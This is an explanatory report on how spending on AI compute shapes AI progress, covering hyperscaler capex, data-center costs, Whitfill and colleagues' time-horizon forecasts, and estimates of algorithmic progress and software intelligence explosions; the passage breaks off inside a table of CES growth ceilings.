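# AI compute spending: its effect on when advanced AI arrives, on competition for chips and power, and on the risks developers take

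## What spending on AI compute buys

Compute is the computing capacity that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence, or the amount of calculation they do with it. Engineers measure that calculation in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation, and the largest AI models have each taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to produce. The work runs on accelerators, which are chips designed for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Hyperscalers are the companies that run cloud data centers on the largest scale: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Some of them also develop AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, mostly rent their compute from cloud companies.

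Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on lasting assets, here mainly data centers, chips and power equipment. The five hyperscalers' capex is on course to nearly double between 2025 and 2026, to about $800 billion, and analysts expect more than $1 trillion in 2027. The amount spent does not by itself determine how much AI progress it buys.

### From a dollar to a data center

Analysts compare AI data centers by electric power, usually against a site with one gigawatt of computing equipment, which at full load draws about as much power as a nuclear reactor produces. *The finances of AI*, a running collection of estimates by the research organization Epoch AI, puts the cost of such a site at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

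Epoch AI also publishes the factors it uses to convert capital into a yearly cost, which are 24 cents per dollar for servers and networking and 13 cents per dollar for the building. Working backward from these factors gives about $21 billion for servers, $3 billion for the network that links them, and $14 billion for the building, cooling, substations and everything else. About 56 cents of each dollar of capex therefore goes to servers, 8 cents to networking and 36 cents to the rest. The inputs are rounded, so this split is accurate to within a few cents at best, though an earlier, higher Epoch AI estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt also left $14 billion for everything other than computing hardware.

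High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data, accounts for 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chips sell for far more than their components cost, and much of the price is the chip designer's profit. The Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon, whose figures appear in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, estimates that the foundry that makes the processor receives only 2.5–3% of data center capital spending. He calculates that the same capital would pay for nearly 19% more racks of servers if the chips carried margins of around 50%, so how much compute a dollar buys depends partly on who sells the chip.

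Electricity for the gigawatt site costs little compared with the site's annual cost of $8.5 billion, which includes capital spread over its useful life. Epoch AI's assumptions of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and 71% utilization imply an electricity bill of about $0.6 billion a year. Rasgon's figure is $1.3 billion, at 15 cents and nearly constant full load. These figures don't measure how hard it is to get enough power. The site's annual cost also depends on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI puts it at about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

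New capacity has a lead time, the delay between deciding to build it and being able to use it. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so much of the capital spending of 2026 becomes usable compute in 2027 or 2028. The servers then run for years, so the world's stock of compute can keep growing for a while even if yearly spending stops growing.

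### What the finished capacity does

Developers use compute in three main ways. Training compute is used to produce a single model. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas before and between large training runs. Inference compute runs the finished model for each user request.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs for its released models. At two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The sample is only three companies, and the error bars are wide. These are also shares of spending, and because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, the final runs' share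 of FLOP may be higher.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for a planned sale of shares, reports compute costs of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at most 27% of that served paying customers, up to $0.64 billion went to free access to Claude, and at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how much of the $5.93 billion went to training and how much to experiments.

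Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Google gives about half of its own AI compute to cloud customers and cloud products, and Meta uses many of its GPUs to select the posts and advertisements people see. If the three developers use a quarter of all AI compute, two thirds of that goes to research, and a tenth of the research compute goes to final training runs, then those runs use less than 2% of AI compute. This calculation combines figures from different companies and years, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful. Still, it suggests that a hyperscaler's spending is a poor guide to the size of the next model.

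### How training compute grows

The compute in a developer's largest training run is a product of four terms:

training compute = yearly spending on compute × FLOP per dollar × share of the chips given to the run × length of the run in years

Because the terms multiply, their growth rates multiply too. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute, and an hour on one accelerator costs $2 and yields 10¹⁸ FLOP of useful work. A dollar then buys 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the year's budget buys 5 × 10²⁷. If the developer gives 20% of its chips to one run for three months, the run uses 5 × 10²⁷ × 0.2 × 0.25 = 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

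A year later, spending has grown 2.5-fold, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOP, and the new run lasts 1.4 times as long. Training compute therefore rises 4.9-fold (2.5 × 1.4 × 1.4), to about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If paying customers need more of the chips and the run gets 15% of them rather than 20%, training compute grows only 3.7-fold for the same spending.

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more. For leading models since 2018, it finds that each year chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Multiplying these factors gives annual growth of about 3.6-fold. The measured growth was 4.2-fold, and the figures differ because some models lack data for one factor or another.

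The third factor, the length of training runs, will stop growing first. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical, since a developer that waits can start with better chips and methods, and it expects leading developers to reach that limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2-fold a year to about 2.7-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, which costs more money. Estimates of all these trends rely heavily on older models, because developers have disclosed little about their largest runs since early 2025.

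Multiplying growth in spending by growth in chip cost-effectiveness gives a rough estimate of how fast the whole industry's computing power is growing. Epoch AI puts growth in hyperscaler capex at about 70% a year and improvement in chip cost-effectiveness at about 30% a year, which together imply 2.2-fold annual growth (1.7 × 1.3). According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has actually grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A single developer's computing power can grow faster than the industry's as long as its share keeps increasing. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold.

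### Effective compute

AI models improve through better methods as well as more hardware. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets the same compute produce a more capable model. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from algorithmic progress since a chosen starting year.

Suppose a developer trains one model with 10²⁶ FLOP and its successor with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and in the meantime researchers cut the compute needed for any given performance to a third of what it was. The successor uses four times as much compute as the first model, but its effective compute is twelve times as large: 4 × 10²⁶ × 3 = 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

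In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) do this calculation for the whole field. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for compute per dollar, 2.5 for investment in hardware and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, investment supplies about 38% of that growth, better hardware 17% and better algorithms 45%. But the algorithmic factor is uncertain. They also cite an estimate of 6, which would double the product to 22.5. The factors aren't independent either, since researchers use a lot of compute to find better algorithms.

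### The size of the bill

Three counts of spending cover 2025 to 2027. Mint (2026) reports Barron's analysis of the five hyperscalers. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* gives figures from the market researcher TrendForce, which also cover the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) covers the most recent quarter.

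| Period | Companies | Capex | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Five hyperscalers | about $420 billion | derived from TrendForce's shares and growth rates (Evertiq) |
| 2025 | Nine, with China | about $467 billion | derived from TrendForce's 90% growth (Evertiq) |
| 2026 | Five hyperscalers | about $799 billion | $330 billion spent by mid-year, $469 billion estimated for the rest (Mint) |
| 2026 | Nine, with China | over $886.7 billion | TrendForce estimate (Evertiq) |
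| 2027 | Major data center operators | over $1 trillion | analysts' estimates (Mint) |
| 2027 | Nine, with China | about $1.3 trillion | TrendForce estimate (Evertiq) |
| Latest quarter | Five hyperscalers | $230.4 billion, against $105.8 billion a year earlier | review of company filings (PYMNTS Intelligence) |

The quarterly figure of $230.4 billion is a trade publication's own tally, but it fits other counts. GeekWire reported $35.1 billion for Amazon alone in the third quarter of 2025, and a third is a plausible share for Amazon of the year-earlier total. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the hyperscalers' spending at $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The $230.4 billion is also about half of what analysts expect for the second half of 2026. It exceeds what the five companies' operations brought in by $31.8 billion, which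 is one reason some investors have grown nervous.

The 2027 estimates deserve less trust because analysts have raised them by an average of 183% since first making them, compared with a usual revision of 33%. As recently as April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the 2026 total at nearly $700 billion.

All of these totals include some non-AI spending because they count property and equipment of every kind, including Amazon's delivery warehouses. Axios notes that some of the money goes to leases and power contracts for future capacity, and some to keeping existing systems running. Epoch AI's narrower measure for the United States puts investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share.

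### Money spent, money promised, money announced

Headlines about AI compute mix different kinds of figures, including current spending and future commitments. Anthropic reported in a filing that it spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. It also disclosed purchase and lease commitments of $895.4 billion, about half of which fall before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would take more than 22 years to spend that much.

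Commitments run so far ahead because Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months in advance and signs for years at a time. Only about $70 billion falls due within twelve months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Anthropic also plans to spend another $125–150 billion on Google's chips and more than $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD. The $895 billion excludes both because neither deal fixes a dollar amount. Some signed agreements were still conditional in the original October filing, from which the New York Times tallied up to $807 billion in commitments, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

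Announcements are even less firm. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025, is a statement of intent that nobody is obliged to fulfill. Adding hyperscalers' capex to developers' commitments also counts some data centers twice. Part of the $110 billion Anthropic has committed to Amazon, for example, pays for data centers already included in Amazon's capex.

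People disagree about what this spending does. Some researchers think AI progress follows compute closely enough that spending plans can help predict when advanced AI will arrive, while others give more weight to better methods. Forecasters often try to predict a milestone such as the automated coder, an AI system that can do all the coding work of a leading AI developer. Many of them extrapolate the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Some also worry about a compute overhang, a stock of available compute that a new method or a lifted restriction could suddenly put to use. Developers compete for chips and power, which are scarce, so a gigawatt that one secures may be unavailable to another. People disagree about whether developers in that position, with hundreds of billions of dollars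 promised before the revenue exists, will keep accepting the safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance that comes from making a system safe.

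## The view that AI progress follows compute

Researchers who expect AI progress to follow compute accept that better methods supply much of the gain. But finding those methods requires experiments, which need chips just as training does. If this view is right, anyone who knows how fast developers' compute will grow can work out how fast models will improve, and a slowdown in building data centers could delay advanced AI by years.

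Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) express this argument as an equation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure AI progress by time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. As measured by METR, a research nonprofit, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew exponentially between 2018 and 2025, at nearly the same rate.

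### How the equation works

The equation uses four quantities that change over time:

- Y is the time horizon.
- C is training compute.
- E is experiment compute.
- A is the efficiency of the developer's algorithms, so A × C is effective compute.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(AC)

F stands for whatever rule turns effective compute into a time horizon. Let γ (gamma) be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Because A and C multiply, their growth rates add:

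growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

All growth rates here are on a logarithmic scale, so halving a growth rate doubles the time that a quantity takes to double.

For the growth of A, they borrow an equation from the economics of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve, and ∝ means "is proportional to". λ (lambda) measures how much more progress a developer gets from more experiment compute. β (beta) measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the easy ones run out. Both are greater than zero.

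Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If experiment compute stays fixed, every improvement makes the next one harder to find, and algorithmic progress slows toward nothing. A can grow at a steady rate only if E^λ grows as fast as A^β, which means:

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If experiment compute starts growing faster, algorithmic progress speeds up until the two balance again. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of this adjustment happens within months.

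They then assume that training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate as the total, which is called research compute below. Substituting the growth of A into the earlier equation gives:

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

If γ is constant, everything in front of the last term is a single number, c. The time horizon's growth rate is then c times the growth rate of compute, so halving compute's growth rate halves the time horizon's. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because both growth rates were steady. If γ had changed, the time horizon's growth rate would have changed while compute's stayed the same. A constant γ makes F a power law, so doubling effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor whether the model starts at one minute or ten hours.

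They estimate γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which together give a c of about 0.89. Ten times as much research compute would therefore lengthen the time horizon about 7.7-fold, with a factor of 2.8 from the larger training run and 2.7 from better algorithms. A c near 1 also fits OpenAI's history, in which compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate.

A working month is about 167 hours, so a model with a time horizon of 16 hours, for example, is 3.4 doublings away from month-long tasks. At one doubling every four months, close to the recent pace, models would reach that point in about 14 months. If compute growth halved, each doubling would take eight months and the wait would be about 27 months.

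### Testing the link between compute and time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether γ is constant by comparing models that differ in compute and little else. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families that each include models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, somewhat less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the remaining time horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

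On logarithmic scales, a constant γ should produce straight lines with the same slope. The researchers fitted one slope to all 30 data points and let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, leaving the largest with too little data for its size. To correct for this, the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same training error, which raised R² to 0.949.

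A fit this good across about four orders of magnitude of compute is decent evidence, but it comes from two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. Some flattening remained after the correction. When they let γ fall as compute rises, R² reached 0.972.

An analysis of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, also suggests that larger training runs still produce better models. GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4 in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models to predict how much that increase should improve performance, and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted.

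Time horizons may be an uneven measure of progress, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024 may have come from passing through this easier range. An extrapolation that includes the range could overestimate future growth, but time horizons have kept growing quickly since passing 30 minutes.

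The tests also cover only half of the argument. They compare models built with the same algorithms, which shows the effect of more training compute but cannot show whether algorithms improve because of the compute spent on experiments.

### What a slowdown would do to the forecast

Whitfill and colleagues examined what would happen if compute grew more slowly, partly because larger investments take longer to turn into capacity. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the wait at four to five years once expansion requires a new chip factory. Whitfill and colleagues based future compute on OpenAI's spending projections, reported by The Information in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its historical rate and that growth after 2030 would continue at the rate projected for the final year. On this path, compute grows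 about as fast as before until 2028 and more slowly afterward.

In the resulting forecast, AI can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The delay is longer at 80% reliability because models have further to go. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured the model's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability but only 27 minutes at 80%. That gap is about 3.4 doublings, which would have to come after the 50% milestone, when compute is already growing slowly. For the same reason, diminishing returns lengthen the delay caused by a slowdown. If γ falls as in the better-fitting curve, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability grows from two years to seven.

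OpenAI has raised its spending plans since then, which moves the forecast dates earlier. In this model, if compute were twice the forecast level in every future year, the time horizon at any given date would be about 1.85 times as long. If growth had slowed so that the time horizon doubled only every 14 months, the extra compute would bring a milestone forward by about a year. A larger change would require compute to keep growing quickly after 2028.

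Time horizons have also doubled faster than every seven months, the trend behind the forecast. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours. If time horizons doubled every four months from there, they would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2027. A slowdown that began in 2028 would then be too late to delay that milestone, but it would still delay AI that can do longer tasks or do them more reliably.

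### Correlation and the missing researchers

Two quantities that both grow exponentially will correlate whether or not one causes the other. OpenAI's staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, for example, so time horizon could track headcount as closely as it tracks compute. To separate the effect of compute from that of other inputs, researchers would need a period in which compute growth changed sharply and growth in the other inputs did not.

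Whitfill and colleagues leave labor out of their main equation because they think compute is the tighter constraint. In an appendix, they add human researchers and give them about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic progress. Halving compute growth then cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% rather than 50%, assuming hiring continues at its old rate. In the 16-hour example, the wait for month-long tasks becomes about 25 months instead of 27. The difference is small partly because compute has grown much faster than staff.

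AI systems that do research could change that, because their labor could grow faster than a human workforce. Whitfill and colleagues assume that software progress does not become self-sustaining and say their model would stop applying if it did, so the model is not evidence that such progress is impossible. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Wu (2026) roughly calculates that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

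In a survey published in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the median response from the company's researchers was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. The trade was hypothetical, but it would make little sense if labor contributed almost nothing to progress.

### GPT-5 and the smaller training run

OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold from one numbered GPT model to the next. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search.

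Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to post-training, the stage after pre-training that teaches a model to do particular kinds of work well. Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made extra post-training so productive that developers could get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training achieve what previously took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI didn't have enough time, data or compute for experiments to apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale, so it used them on a smaller model.

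The gains of 2025 extended beyond OpenAI. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% to 25% in the first ten months of the year. They say this and similar improvements came mostly without larger training runs.

Defenders of the compute view can reply that all research compute should be counted, not only final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on all research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments. This fits the equation, in which experiment compute improves the algorithms.

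But the increase in spending looks too small to explain how much the time horizon grew. Spending rose 1.8-fold, and if each dollar bought 30% more compute, research compute rose about 2.3-fold. With c at 0.89, the time horizon should have roughly doubled over the year, or grown about 1.4-fold if training compute didn't grow at all. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, a 4.5-fold increase in eight months. This gap makes the equation a poor guide to a single year, but it doesn't refute a long-run relationship, because the spending figures are rough and new compute takes time to produce better models.

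By Lee's figures, the time horizon grew 45-fold over the longer period from GPT-4 to GPT-5, from 4 minutes to 3 hours. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, and GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. With γ at 0.454, tenfold training compute lengthens the time horizon only 2.8-fold. Better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 16, so their efficiency would have to rise about twelvefold a year. Whitfill and colleagues' central estimate is 3.5-fold a year, although their interval is wide enough to include twelvefold. On these numbers, larger training runs directly supplied at most about a quarter of the growth in time horizons, measured on a logarithmic scale. The compute view therefore depends mostly on the claim that experiment compute produced the other three quarters.

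The reasoning methods may also have been a temporary boost. Post-training began as such a small part of the budget that developers could increase it tenfold every few months without running out of chips. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that this could not last much more than a year, and that growth in training compute would then probably return to its earlier trend. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis of METR's January 2026 figures, also predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training makes up a large share of compute spending.

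### What happened in 2026

The predicted slowdown hadn't clearly appeared by November 2026. When METR (2026) replaced some of its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time for leading models at four months, which is eightfold growth a year.

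Compute may not have grown fast enough to explain all of the observed growth in time horizons. Spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, so their compute is growing about 5.2-fold and 3.9-fold a year. At those rates, the equation implies that time horizons would double every six or seven months, so compute would account for roughly 60–70% of the observed pace. This comparison is rough because the spending also covers compute for customers and METR's trend includes other developers.

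The time-horizon estimates are also uncertain. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The old trend of doubling every seven months would have gone from GPT-5's 3 hours to about 5.4 hours by February, which is just inside that interval. METR's doubling time changed in January because METR revised its estimates for existing models, lowering those for older models and raising those for newer ones.

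In November, METR extended its measurements again, adding longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress remained exponential on some tasks, but models were weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for instance, its staff judged none of the results useful.

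The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines models' performance into a single score, has risen steadily for years. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% reliability among the models METR tested. The best score reflects progress at several companies, and the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. One developer's compute is therefore an imperfect match for the trend in the best models, so a forecast based only on OpenAI warrants caution.

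The most serious recent challenge to this view comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which ended in October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models' scores on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that this was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". Its best guess was that AI assistance in research caused about 80% of the acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered this figure very uncertain. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new data, more hiring or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted (RSI is recursive self-improvement,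 in which AI systems help to build better successors).

This is hard to reconcile with a fixed ratio between compute growth and progress, but it isn't conclusive. METR's statement concerns training compute, and under the equation, progress could have sped up if experiment compute had accelerated instead. Rodriguez reads the finding more broadly and concludes that more computing power isn't the explanation. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam describes, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with other developers. METR says that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster.

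The cause of a single jump in capability is hard to identify, as Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, shows. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that the jump might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. Anthropic credited human research, while Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* names greater training compute as another likely factor. The blogger thezvi acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from public models alone could fit one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. But Anthropic's unreleased models continued the faster trend, which makes a one-time increase in compute a less convincing explanation.

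A longer time horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean that AI can do equally long projects at work. Naam estimates that AI agents are 80% reliable on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. Estimates based on capability indexes are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. OpenAI nevertheless reports clear progress on longer tasks. Its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. So even if compute predicts METR's time horizon well, AI may not be able to do month-long research projects until years after it can do month-long benchmark tasks.

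A better test of the compute view would compare experiment compute with algorithmic progress inside a developer, month by month. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate while experiment compute barely grew, the view's central claim would fail. METR had access to Anthropic's compute data, but Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would risk showing other developers how to go faster.

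## The view that software improvements matter more

A developer can get a better model by buying more compute or by waiting for methods that need less of it. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result tenfold every year, a developer with five times as much compute as its rival is only about eight months ahead. If they cut it threefold every year, the lead is about 18 months. Researchers who think software improvements matter more tend to favor the tenfold figure, and they expect AI systems to do more and more of the work of finding new methods.

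GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at many tasks with less training compute, which fits the view that software improvements matter more. Supporters of this view also make a larger claim about what happens once AI can do research by itself. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes the argument of Tom Davidson, a senior fellow at the nonprofit Forethought, who thinks fewer than a hundred people drive the biggest advances in AI today. A company whose AI worked at their level could run thousands or millions of copies. Those copies could improve the software, which would let the same chips run more copies, or smarter ones, and those would improve the software again. Forethought calls the extreme case a software intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating without any new hardware. The data centers planned for 2030 would then have little influence on when advanced AI arrives, because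 the chips already installed would be enough.

Good ideas get harder to find, though, so more researchers don't guarantee acceleration. The usual test is r, the returns to software research. When the total research effort to date doubles, software becomes 2^r times as efficient. On a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient supports about twice as much AI research. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), finds that published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Some of them assume that software improves threefold a year. If the same research effort had produced tenfold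 improvement a year, r would be about twice as high.

### How fast software improves

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied 230 models and estimated that the compute needed to predict text equally well falls to about a third each year. In December 2025, Epoch AI used its capabilities index instead and found a sixfold yearly gain. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, estimated 16-fold to 60-fold for catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's result.

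| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval, with updated data) |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6-fold | 2 to 50 across model families |
| Scher, 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold, with 20-fold as his overall guess | 2 to 200 (80% interval) |
| Ho's overall guess, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) |

Some of the disagreement comes from small samples. One common method picks a level of performance, lists the models that reached it, and measures how quickly their training compute fell. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year. Ho excludes cases like this, but the remaining trend lines are often fitted to only a handful of models.

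The other common method fits one equation to many models at once. Ho and his co-authors used a version that assumes every developer has equally good software at any given date. But the developers with the most compute tend to have better methods too, so the equation can't cleanly separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the time-horizon forecast in the previous section, calculated that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of the published one.

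The studies also measure different things. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT for 3% of the training compute, but the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself. Distillation doesn't help anyone exceed the best existing model, so a high catch-up rate is weak evidence about when the first advanced AI will arrive. However, some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

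None of these studies captures post-training well, because developers publish little about the compute they spend on it. Ho tries to include it in his tenfold figure but doesn't claim much precision. Most of the evidence suggests that software improves several-fold a year, which is a large contribution, but it doesn't show that the improvement would continue if compute stopped growing.

### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

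If a million AI researchers shared the compute now available for experiments, most of their ideas might have to wait to be tested. Whether that happens depends on how well they can substitute thinking for experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) analyzes the problem with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which economists normally use for labor and machinery:

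Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is compute, and L is research labor, both human and AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight α is 0.5, so the two inputs count equally. ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a negative value means progress requires both.

If ρ = −0.2, compute stays at 1, and research labor increases from 1 to 1,000, then K^ρ is still 1, while L^ρ falls to 1,000^−0.2, or about 0.25. The bracket is the average of the two, about 0.63. Raising that to the power 1/ρ, which is −5, gives about 10, so a thousand times as much labor makes progress about ten times as fast.

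As labor increases further, L^ρ shrinks toward zero while the compute term stays at 0.5, so the speed approaches a limit of 0.5^−5 = 32. Even with unlimited superhuman AI researchers, a developer would have to buy more chips to go faster than 32 times today's pace.

When ρ is 0, the function takes the Cobb-Douglas form, Y = K^0.5 × L^0.5. The inputs multiply each other, so adding labor raises output without limit. The table shows the speed of progress relative to today, with compute held fixed.

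| ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
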